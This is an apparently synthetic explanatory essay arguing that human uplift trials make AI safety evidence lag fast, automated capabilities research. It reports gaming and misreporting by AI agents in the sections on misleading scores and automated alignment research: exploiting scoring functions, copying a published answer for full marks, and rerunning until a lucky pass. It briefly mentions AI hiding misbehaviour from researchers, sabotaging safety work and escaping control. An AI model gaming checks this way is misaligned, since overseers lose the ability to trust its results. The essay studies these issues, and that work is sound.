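# Whether AI Safety Decisions Depend on Slow Human Trials More Than Capabilities Work Does

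## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies that build AI models must decide when a model is safe enough to release and with what protections, and governments must decide what to require of those companies. Some of the evidence for these decisions comes quickly, since a computer can mark a model's exam answers in an afternoon. Finding out what people can do with the model takes much longer, because it usually means recruiting participants, giving the model to about half of them, and waiting for results. Developers and outside testers both report that stronger models are already out by the time such a study ends. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, which raises the question of whether the delay will get worse.

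Two experiments give an idea of how much experiments vary in speed. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, set an AI agent to work on the code that trains a small language model. The agent makes a change, trains the model for five minutes, checks a score, keeps or discards the change and starts again, about twelve times an hour. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with AI models and the internet, the others with the internet alone. One graphics card running day and night for eight weeks could complete some 16,000 of Karpathy's experiments. That comparison overstates the computer's advantage, since a five-minute run on a tiny model settles very little by itself, but no number of such runs would show whether a novice with a chatbot can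 grow cells.

### Loss, benchmarks, trials and uplift

A language model learns by predicting text one small chunk, or token, at a time. *Training loss* is a number for how badly it predicts: the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is high when the token that actually came next had a low one. Karpathy's score, validation bits per byte, is a close relative. On a text of $N$ bytes that the model did not train on, it equals

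$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token that turned up at position $t$. A token with probability one half costs one bit, a token with probability one quarter costs two, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Dividing by bytes keeps the score comparable between models that cut text into tokens differently.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, usually one that a program can apply. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss and benchmark marks are both *automated scores*, meaning results that a computer produces without human participants. People wrote the virology questions, but the next model can be tested on them without recruiting anyone.

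In a *randomized trial*, researchers assign participants to different conditions at random to find out whether one thing causes another. In the biology study, one group had the AI models and the comparison group, called the *control group*, did not. People who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't; they may be more motivated, or better with computers. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, so if the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the AI is the likely reason. Here, a *human trial* means any study that randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI system, or with different systems, and compares the results.

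*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. If 30 people in 100 succeed with the system and 20 in 100 succeed without it, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. It can also be zero or negative. Uplift on tasks that would help someone cause serious harm is called *misuse uplift*. The figure depends on what the control group can use. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, who described some control groups that had only basic internet search and others that could consult human experts. Two trials of the same model can therefore produce different uplift figures that are both correct.

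*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and counts any use of AI to carry out parts of that sequence as automation. The term therefore covers both asking a chatbot for hypotheses and leaving the whole sequence to a team of agents. Current practice is somewhere in between. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, AI systems did 1% of research and development work with no more than broad human supervision in March 2026 and 26% by August, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In a statement that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic also reported that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured.

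### The argument in five premises

The argument concerns *capabilities work* (research meant to make AI systems more capable) and the evidence people use to judge whether the resulting systems are safe.

1. Automated capabilities work gets fast feedback, because an agent or a researcher can read an automated score within minutes or hours of making a change.
2. Some important safety decisions turn on quantities that involve people: what people can do with a model, or what it does to them.
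3. Nobody can speed up trials with people as much as computation.
4. Quick stand-in measures do not replace those trials well enough.
5. Without the trials, safety decisions are worse, or they have to wait.

Conclusion: safety evidence systematically lags behind the models it concerns, and it lags more as the automation of AI research advances.

Premise 1, on fast feedback, holds wherever researchers can write down a score and compute it quickly. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) says that Karpathy's method extends to any task with "a fast, scriptable metric". A lot of AI research fits that description, but inventing new methods may fit it less well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, after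 experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents fell well short even though they could run experiments, so capabilities work is evidently limited by more than the speed of feedback.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. Premise 2 is limited to "some" thresholds because they don't all depend on what a person can do with a model's help. One that does, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Another threshold covers systems that could replace all of Anthropic's own research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that have dramatically sped up AI progress.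 A developer could learn a lot about whether a system meets this second threshold without recruiting novices, so the argument applies much less to it.

Premise 3 is a matter of degree. Software can shorten the design of a trial and the analysis of its data, but it can't reduce a novice's eight weeks of practice to an afternoon. Money also doesn't speed up a trial the way it speeds up computing, because recruiting ten times as many people makes the result more precise but doesn't produce it sooner.

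The argument depends mostly on premise 4. A *stand-in measure* is a quick measurement that people use in place of a human trial because they think it predicts the trial's result. If one did so reliably, nobody would need the trial, and its length would hardly matter. For a while, benchmarks helped with *ruling out a risk*, which means showing that a model is below a capability threshold. METR explains that developers could point to models that did worse than experts on biology questions as part of that case. Once models beat the experts, developers could no longer make that inference. But a high score does not establish that a model is above the threshold, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from getting a beginner through it. Anthropic (2026) described this problem when it revised its policy in February. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but the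 passes were not a strong argument that the risk was low or that it was high. The company had also supported a long laboratory trial, but it called the results ambiguous, in large part because more powerful models existed by the time such studies finished.

Under Premise 5, decisions must either wait or be worse, and the evidence so far goes against the first alternative. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. It is harder to judge whether decisions made this way are worse. Anthropic took the same precautionary approach and reported one drawback, that its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for getting other companies and governments to act too. Bengio and colleagues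 call the general problem the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

### Slow, slower, and falling further behind

People who worry about the pace of safety evidence may mean that the evidence arrives slowly, that it arrives more slowly than the feedback capabilities researchers get, or that this difference is growing. Someone could accept the first two claims and reject the third.

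The claim that safety evidence is slow is only about how long the evidence takes to gather. It requires that some decisions depend on facts about people (premise 2), that no quick measure can replace trials (premise 4), and that trials take weeks to years. It doesn't depend on anything about AI research, and medical researchers have worked with slow trials for decades.

Premise 1 adds that the evidence is *slower than capabilities feedback*. It is fairer to compare a trial with the time a developer needs to produce a better model than with a five-minute training run, because a trial gives a finished answer, while the run is one small step in a long search. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a leading developer's training run can take three months or more, which is longer than the biology trial's eight weeks in the laboratory. But those eight weeks were only the part with participants.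 The *evidence lag* is the time from the decision to study a question to a usable answer, so it also includes preparation and analysis. For the biology trial, METR describes more than a year of dedicated work by a team of four.

The claim that the difference is *growing* requires the most support. It depends on premise 3 at full strength and on a further assumption, not supplied by premise 1, that automation makes stronger models arrive sooner. It also depends on whether the difference is measured in months or in *release intervals*, where a release interval is the typical time between one leading model and a clearly stronger one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study has an evidence lag of twelve months and the release interval is four months, so the answer comes three models late. Automation then cuts the lag to nine months and the release interval to two. The answer now comes three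 months sooner, and the difference between the two periods has shrunk from eight months to seven, but the answer is four and a half models late instead of three.

For anyone deciding about the newest model, the evidence lag is usually best measured in models rather than time, since that shows how far they must extrapolate from the evidence. The lag in models rises whenever the release interval shrinks by a larger proportion than the lag in time. The release interval may not shrink that much. Chan, Winter and colleagues list several things that could hold capabilities research back however much of it AI does, including the supply of computing power and the length of training runs. If those keep the release interval unchanged while software reduces the paperwork around trials, the lag would shrink in both time and models.

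Premise 5, that decisions suffer without the trials, is the reason these claims about speed matter, though none of them depends on it. If decisions were just as good without the trials, doubling the lag would do no harm.

### Safety research and safety decisions

"Safety" covers two activities that automation may affect very differently. Safety research is the search for methods, such as ways to train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to catch an agent that is cheating. Safety decisions, the main subject of the argument, are choices about particular systems and rules, such as whether to release a model, which safeguards to put on it, or what a law should require.

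Classifiers illustrate the difference between safety research and safety decisions. Anthropic and other companies have built classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block material that could help with weapons. Improving a classifier is research, and a computer can score much of that work by running the classifier on harmful and harmless requests and counting its mistakes. The decision about whether a given model is dangerous enough to need a classifier depends on what people could do with the model without it. An automated laboratory could therefore improve the classifier quickly without learning which models need one. As an early success for automated safety research, Chan, Winter and colleagues cite AI systems that autonomously found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had.

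The division isn't exact. Properly testing a method for making a chatbot less manipulative, for example, may take a human trial, because the method is only as good as its effect on the people who talk to the chatbot. Safety research may also trail capabilities work for a reason that recruiting trial participants faster would not fix. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that safety could be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, for instance if an AI system hides its misbehaviour from the researchers checking for it.

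Safety decisions also have deadlines. METR puts the time between the end of a model's training and its planned release at days or a few weeks. Researchers can apply a safety method that arrives six months late to the next model, but a trial result that late describes a model people may have stopped using, and someone has to judge how much of it carries over to the current one. A trial that misses a release can still inform lawmaking, because a legislature can spend a year or two on a bill.

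## How quickly automated capabilities research gets its feedback

Karpathy's autoresearch is the easiest automated research system to follow, because only three of its files matter. The first prepares the training text and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the training code, all of which the agent may rewrite. The third contains plain-English instructions from the person in charge. In each cycle, the agent edits the training code, for example to try a different learning rate (how far each training step moves the model), then runs the code for five minutes. If the result beats the best score so far, the edited code becomes the starting point for the next cycle. If it doesn't, the agent restores the old code.

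Every run lasts the same five minutes, so the agent can compare very different changes on one machine, including changes to model size. But such short runs also bias the search, because a change that helps only after a day of training looks like a failure after five minutes, and the agent discards it.

### What automated systems have found

*‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the agent ran for two days, tried about 700 changes and found 20 that sped up training. Some 97% of the experiments did not speed up training, which hardly matters when each one takes five minutes. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster as a result. The gains held at the larger size, but that model was still fairly small and many steps in size below a leading model.

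Other groups soon got better results from the same setup. Several dozen people and hundreds of their agents pooled improvements to the code, and their best version lowered the score to 0.9372 bits per byte. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), from Recursive, a company that builds automated research systems, describes a system that reached 0.9109 starting from the same code. Recursive estimates that the pooled version needs about 1.3 times as much training time as its own to match the original overnight run. The system also set a record for training another small model to a fixed score, cutting the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. Recursive chose these benchmarks partly for their "tight feedback loops", so they are close to a best case for automated research.

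The best example from full-scale training is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. A researcher gives it a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a function that scores any candidate (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). Language models propose variants, the function scores them, and the models use the best ones to propose more. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up one of the kernels in Gemini, Google's family of leading models, by 23%. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chips, in this case multiplying matrices. AlphaEvolve does this kind of work in days, while experts used to take weeks.

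Gemini's total training time, however, fell by only 1%, because the kernel was a small part of the job. If the kernel took up a fraction $f$ of the training time, making it 23% faster saved

$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right)\approx 0.19f$$

of the total. A saving of 1% therefore implies that $f$ was about 5%, and even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that. On a three-month training run, 1% is about a day. The gain was real at full scale and still brought the next model forward by very little.

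AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool at Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a chip's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recommends such systems for safety research too, on problems where researchers can express success as a number.

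Agents have also carried out all of *post-training* for a small model, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions and solves problems. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight graphics processors (GPUs) each and a raw model with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The agents raised its average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3 in 104 hours, for about $11,800. The developer's own post-trained version scored 66.5. The agents' model also matched the developer's on other tasks that the agents didn't know existed, scoring 48.2 against 47.9, so they had not simply tuned it to the questions they could see. The tie depends on one kind of task, in which the model carries out a series of actions. Without it, the agents' model trails by one to two points.

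The agents got there by combining known methods, and larger trials have found the same pattern. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) covers 153 runs by 18 AI models, each with eight GPUs and no internet access. The task was to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible, starting from a recipe that took 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. The best agent, running on Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, so fast feedback can evidently take an agent most of the way to a human record without one. The lack of new methods fits Owen and Bye's finding that agents recovered only a small part of the gain from a technique they had never seen.

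### Eight weeks of experiments

The feedback slows down as soon as the model gets bigger. For Zhou and colleagues, the wait for a result was the time to train plus the time to evaluate:

$$\tau_{\text{feedback}}=\tau_{\text{train}}+\tau_{\text{evaluate}}$$

A typical job used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training favours the answers that a program marks correct. The job took 1.6 hours and the full evaluation another 26 minutes, about two hours in all. The laboratory phase of the biology trial lasted eight weeks, or 1,344 hours. In that time, one machine running these jobs one after another would produce about 660 results.

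| Experiment | Time to a result | Results in eight weeks, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's small model | 5 minutes | about 16,000 |
| Reinforcement learning on the 4-billion-parameter model of Zhou and colleagues | about 2 hours | about 660 |
| Full training run for a leading model | 3 months or more | none |

Running experiments in parallel produces more results in the same time. The four agents got 255 full evaluations in their 104 hours, a rate that would give about 3,300 in eight weeks. But more machines don't make any one result arrive sooner unless the job can be split between them. An agent that needs one result to choose the next experiment still has to wait for it.

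Even instantaneous agents would have finished the campaign less than a tenth sooner, because the agents were working for about 9% of it and waiting for their jobs for 87%. A typical agent turn lasted four seconds. GPU time accounted for 91% of the cost.

AI researchers had predicted this bottleneck. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine each worker replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The researchers guessed that this 900-fold increase in thinking would speed up progress only 2 to 20 times, and most of them said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. The interviews took place in March 2024 with only five people, all of whom the interviewers already knew, so they are weak evidence for any particular number. The timings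 from *Athanor* are better evidence that computing is the constraint, though they come from one campaign on one small model.

A company can get past some of this by buying more computing power. Amazon says Recursive has signed a multi-year computing deal worth $410 million with AWS, Amazon's cloud business. But every extra experiment takes computing power that the company could have used to train or run its main models.

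### When a quick score misleads

Fast feedback is less useful if the result doesn't carry over to the model a developer wants to build. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tuned image classifiers. On a model with 5.8 million parameters and ten image categories, the agent gained 0.68 percentage points by dropping mixup, a technique that trains the model on blends of two pictures. On a model with 22 million parameters and a hundred categories, it gained 0.77 points by restoring mixup. The agent had carried over the old setting and didn't check it until a person prompted it to. Since the model and the task both changed, the experiment can't separate their effects. Developers often change both when they move to a new generation of models.

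Small tests can also lead researchers to reject methods that would have worked on larger models. One researcher in the Forethought interviews gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which might do nothing for GPT-2 but work well on the much larger GPT-3. A laboratory that tried every idea on tiny models first could have dropped one of the field's most useful methods.

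Deciding which small experiments to trust takes judgement, and agents of early 2026 were poor at it. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) set agents 140 tasks that called for better machine-learning methods, such as a new architecture or a new way to train. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0, against 42.6 for the best human methods. In another test, on five language-model training tasks, agents could trade two of their three full-size runs for up to 20 smaller ones of their own design. Only one of the five AI models did better with this freedom. Opus 4.6 ran many experiments and still did worse. All five models are now several versions old, so their scores probably understate what current agents can do. Even an agent with better judgement would still need a large run to confirm that a method works at large scale.

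A benchmark also stops giving useful feedback when it is *saturated*, meaning that models get nearly everything right and the score can no longer separate a good model from a better one. In *Athanor*, the agents' final model got 98.9 out of 100 on the multi-step action tasks whose scores they saw, but 78.8 on unseen tasks of the same kind. The model could still improve a lot, but the agents could no longer measure that improvement with their own score. Someone then has to write harder tasks, which takes longer than running them.

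A score can rise without the model getting better. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that AlphaEvolve's candidates can exploit the scoring function, for example by returning a kind of output it wasn't written to handle. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to review 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks. They found such shortcuts in two thirds of the tasks in AutoLab, a set of research problems for agents. In one task, which was to discover an efficient sorting procedure, the agent wrote out the best published answer with no sign of a search and received full marks. Where Shao and colleagues could compare scores with and without the shortcut, the shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00 on tasks with a top score of 1.

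Researchers can block many of these shortcuts with checks that take more computing. In earlier experiments, Prime Intellect saw agents repeat a run until it passed the statistical test by luck. It now accepts a record only if eight runs, from random starting points that the agent can't choose, beat the target on average by a set margin. The chance of a lucky pass is then about one in a thousand, but confirming a result takes eight times as much computing as a single run. Outsiders often can't make such checks themselves. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that 83% of 24 automated research systems came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

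### From small experiments to the next leading model

Kahn reports that Karpathy expects leading companies to have agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". Results take longer and cost more at each larger scale, and Chan, Winter and colleagues note that the final training run can take three months or more. Premise 1 is therefore right about small experiments, which produce results in minutes or hours, but much less so about the large runs that determine whether an idea goes into a leading model.

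Developers can release models more often than those long runs suggest, because they can start one run before another ends or give an existing base model different post-training. For instance, the agents in *Athanor* improved a model from a family in which the developer has released three versions of the same size with different post-training.

The models researchers tested give a rough idea of how often new ones are released. In May 2026, Lyu and colleagues reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. By August, Prime Intellect had tested Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and by October Zhou and colleagues had used Opus 5.5. If Opus 4.7 was the newest Opus model in May, Anthropic released three more in about five months, or about one every seven weeks. Researchers also tested newer models from other developers, with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 in the May results and GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in the August results.

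A new version may not be clearly stronger than the last, but Opus 5 seems to have been, at least at research. After 24 hours on Prime Intellect's task, its best run had cut 245 steps from the starting recipe, compared with 110 for Opus 4.8. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps. Counting only Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 as clear improvements gives a release interval of about eleven weeks. Publication dates trail release dates by an unknown amount, so either figure could be off by several weeks, but two to three months is a reasonable estimate of the release interval for a single leading developer in 2026.

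A human trial has to keep up with a ten-week period, which is about 20,000 times as long as a five-minute run.

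## Which questions need human participants

A ten-week release interval is a problem only for questions that require a human trial, and many safety questions don't. For example, a developer can test whether a model refuses dangerous requests by sending it some and checking its responses.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts safety evaluations by what they examine: the AI system itself, people interacting with it, or the society around them. Misinformation raises questions of all three types. A program can check how often a model makes false statements. Testing whether people believe those statements requires an experiment with readers, and the result may depend on who the readers are and whether the text is labeled as AI-written. The societal question is whether public trust in the news declines, which depends partly on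 institutions such as fact-checkers. Capabilities research can be sorted in the same way.

| What researchers measure | Safety examples | Capabilities examples | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals); deception on a test | Training loss; whether code runs | Automated scores, sometimes human judges |
| A person using the model | Misuse uplift; persuasion | Productivity; whether users get more done with a new version | Human trials |
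| Society over time | Trust in the news; rates of AI-assisted crime | Effects on jobs and economic growth | Observation after release |

Questions about a person using a model need human participants, whether the aim is safety or capabilities. A trial of whether AI helps programmers has the same basic design as a trial of whether it helps attackers. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers in both fields call what they measure "uplift".

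A study can involve people without having participants in this sense. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who judge a model's answers from people whose own performance the model might change. Google, for example, asked experts to judge whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It used the experts' judgments to measure only the models' performance.

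As agents improve, testing the model alone may answer some questions that now need human participants. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift studies measure how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people succeed at a task alone, 30% succeed with the AI, and the AI alone succeeds in 29% of attempts. The uplift is ten points, but an automated test of the AI would have revealed nearly all of the danger. This could happen with cyberattacks, where an agent can carry out every step on a computer. It is less likely in a laboratory, where somebody has to handle the samples. An automated test is also less informative when the AI fails than when it succeeds, because a person might supply the step it gets wrong.

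Trials are a poor fit for questions about effects on society, because these effects spread between people and a control group can't avoid them. Weidinger and colleagues point out that an effect too small to detect in individual conversations can matter across a whole population. Most evidence on these questions comes after release, so it can arrive later than the results of any trial.

### Safety research without participants

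Most safety evaluations test the model alone. Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the field in October 2023 and found few evaluations that examined people using AI systems or the effects on society. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers 210 safety benchmarks. These counts reflect what researchers find practical to measure, which may differ from what decisions require. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that scores on safety benchmarks often rise simply because models become more capable.

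Still, automated scores are good enough for some safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents had found training methods that reduce ten well-known *alignment failures*, ways in which a model behaves contrary to its developer's intentions. The failures included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

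For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would study earlier research, propose a training method, train a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and send it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared code and results, so they could build on one another's work. On each of three to five benchmarks, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

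$$c=\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before training}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{score before training}}$$

It then combined the benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of the $n$ values of $c$, which is the $n$th root of their product. A method that achieved 40% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 27% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark. The program also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

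For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also appeared in almost all the audits with Petri, an automated tool that tests a model with conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. The failures became less common but did not disappear. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, for instance, the full system achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

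Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150. But fast feedback is what makes it possible to try 150 methods, and an agent cost only about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher. The agents cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a lucky score, and Chen and colleagues excluded those attempts.

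In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit, close to the 72% the released model scored after Anthropic's full alignment training. Because Sonnet 5 was working to raise this same score, the result is weaker evidence of general improvement than the results on unseen benchmarks.

None of these experiments needed anyone to use the models, and the half-hour training runs were as quick as much of capabilities research. So premise 2 would be wrong about safety research in general. Progress may be slower on failures that are harder to provoke. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment long even without participants. Capabilities researchers will have a similar problem when they test whether an agent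 can complete a days-long task.

### The people capabilities work depends on

Capabilities research also needs people, and far more of them than safety trials do. Developers use human preferences to teach models which answers are better. Chen and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2-Chat, whose training used more than 1.4 million comparisons by people. Specialised work requires experts. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to define good work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature on these professionals, describes a project in which several hundred of them wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria. Each task took several hours.

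This has become a large business. Mercor, which recruits such experts, says its annual recurring revenue has reached $2 billion (Lazarus, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, 2026). Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for lawyers (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026).

Most work still has no good public benchmark. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that the benchmarks models have not yet saturated cover only 924 of the 18,797 tasks that make up American jobs. They cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells the kind of data that would fill these gaps, and its map leaves out developers' private tests, so true coverage is probably higher. Even so, capabilities researchers evidently lack a quick way to score much of what they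 want models to do.

Capabilities work also relies on people, but they may slow it less than they slow safety trials. Judges comparing answers can divide the work, so a thousand people can do in a day what would take ten people a hundred days, but novices in a laboratory trial can't divide up their practice in the same way. Expert-written tasks can also be reused. Once a lawyer has written the marking criteria, an AI model can often apply them to the answers of every later version of the model being tested, whereas a stronger model may require a new misuse trial.

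Some capabilities questions do need participants. A developer can find out whether a new version helps users finish their work by running a live product test, which gives that version to a random selection of users and compares them with the rest. This is a human trial, but the developer already has the users and can often read the results from its own records. Proof of commercial value can take much longer. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, gives the example of judging a business strategy by whether it makes money, which produces few results and takes a long time to produce each one. A developer trying to teach a model good business strategy would have a feedback problem at least as bad as that of a misuse trial.

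But the developer can release the model before solving it, let customers discover what the model is good for, and use their complaints to improve the next version. If the new version is worse, customers can usually go back to the old one. For biological weapons, the same approach would mean learning that a model was dangerous only after someone had used it to make a weapon. Months without an attack would also be weak evidence of safety, since very few people attempt one.

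Developers can learn about some other harms after release. If a chatbot gives bad advice or makes some users unhealthily dependent on it, the developer may notice and change it, though by then it will have harmed some users. Testing with human participants before release is therefore most valuable when the possible harm is severe and irreversible. For milder harms, the developer could run a trial on its own users, as it does for capabilities, perhaps starting with a small group.

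### Research that is hard to judge

Safety research can also be slow because it is hard to tell when it has succeeded. Carlsmith distinguishes three types of research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, researchers have a clear score to improve, such as training loss or how often a model deceives its users. In ordinary experimental science, they must also decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. In conceptual research, such as working out how a future AI system might escape human control, they rely almost entirely on thinking and arguing.

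Both safety and capabilities research include work of the first two types. Carlsmith expects much of alignment research to be about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics, where people have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. Human trials also count as ordinary experiments. A trial may take a year, but it ends with a count of how many people succeeded, and researchers broadly agree on how to analyse such a count. Researchers may still disagree about a conceptual question after decades, even if studying it requires no participants.

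Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI agents could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if none of them were trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much a test of today's model reveals about a more capable successor. Researchers can't settle this by giving the successor a chance to do serious harm and watching what it does.

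Another is to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a mistake. Suppose ten papers suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is 20%. Automation could make this worse, because agents that share training data may make the same mistakes, and reviewers would have far more papers to check.

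Most sciences correct such mistakes eventually. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory showed otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not correct their mistakes in time, since people could release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. They do not measure how often reviewers miss errors, and the results of Chen and colleagues show that plenty of alignment research has a usable score. The argument is much stronger for the overall judgement that a very capable system is safe, which researchers could get wrong even if every benchmark result were right.

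In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Wehner made a rough numerical comparison with capabilities research. He forecast the order in which AI will speed up progress tenfold in ten research areas, five in safety and five in capabilities. Each area was rated from 1 to 10 on seven weighted factors, with higher numbers meaning that automation would help more. The average ratings within each group are as follows.

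| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour rather than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Low risk that AI systems sabotage the work | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
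| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Capabilities research scores higher mainly because of feedback. Without that factor, the difference between the weighted averages falls from 1.24 to 0.08. Safety research has a large advantage in depending less on computing power, which extra AI workers don't supply. The two groups' scores also overlap. Wehner gave research on dangerous-capability tests 5.93 and improvements to pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) 5.37.

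These numbers combine one person's educated guesses with ratings from three chatbots, and took about a week to produce. Wehner is uncertain about both the ratings and the weights, and says the method ignores how much researchers can work in parallel and where people slow the work down. So the forecast gives almost no information about human trials. Its rating for dangerous-capability tests assumes fairly short tasks, which is reasonable for a benchmark but not for a laboratory trial. Assuming longer tasks would lower the score for that part of safety work, while results like those of Chen and colleagues would justify a higher feedback rating for other parts.

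Only some safety decisions need human trials. A decision needs them if it depends on what people can do with a model, or on what the model does to them, and testing the model alone can't settle the question. The trials need to happen before release if the harm could be too serious to learn about from users afterward. Help with biological weapons is the clearest example.

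## Trials of whether AI helps people misuse biology

The argument that safety evidence will fall behind is strongest for the misuse of biology, because making a biological weapon means working with living material, and for now people have to do most of that work by hand. A model could describe every step correctly and still be of little use to a novice who keeps contaminating the samples.

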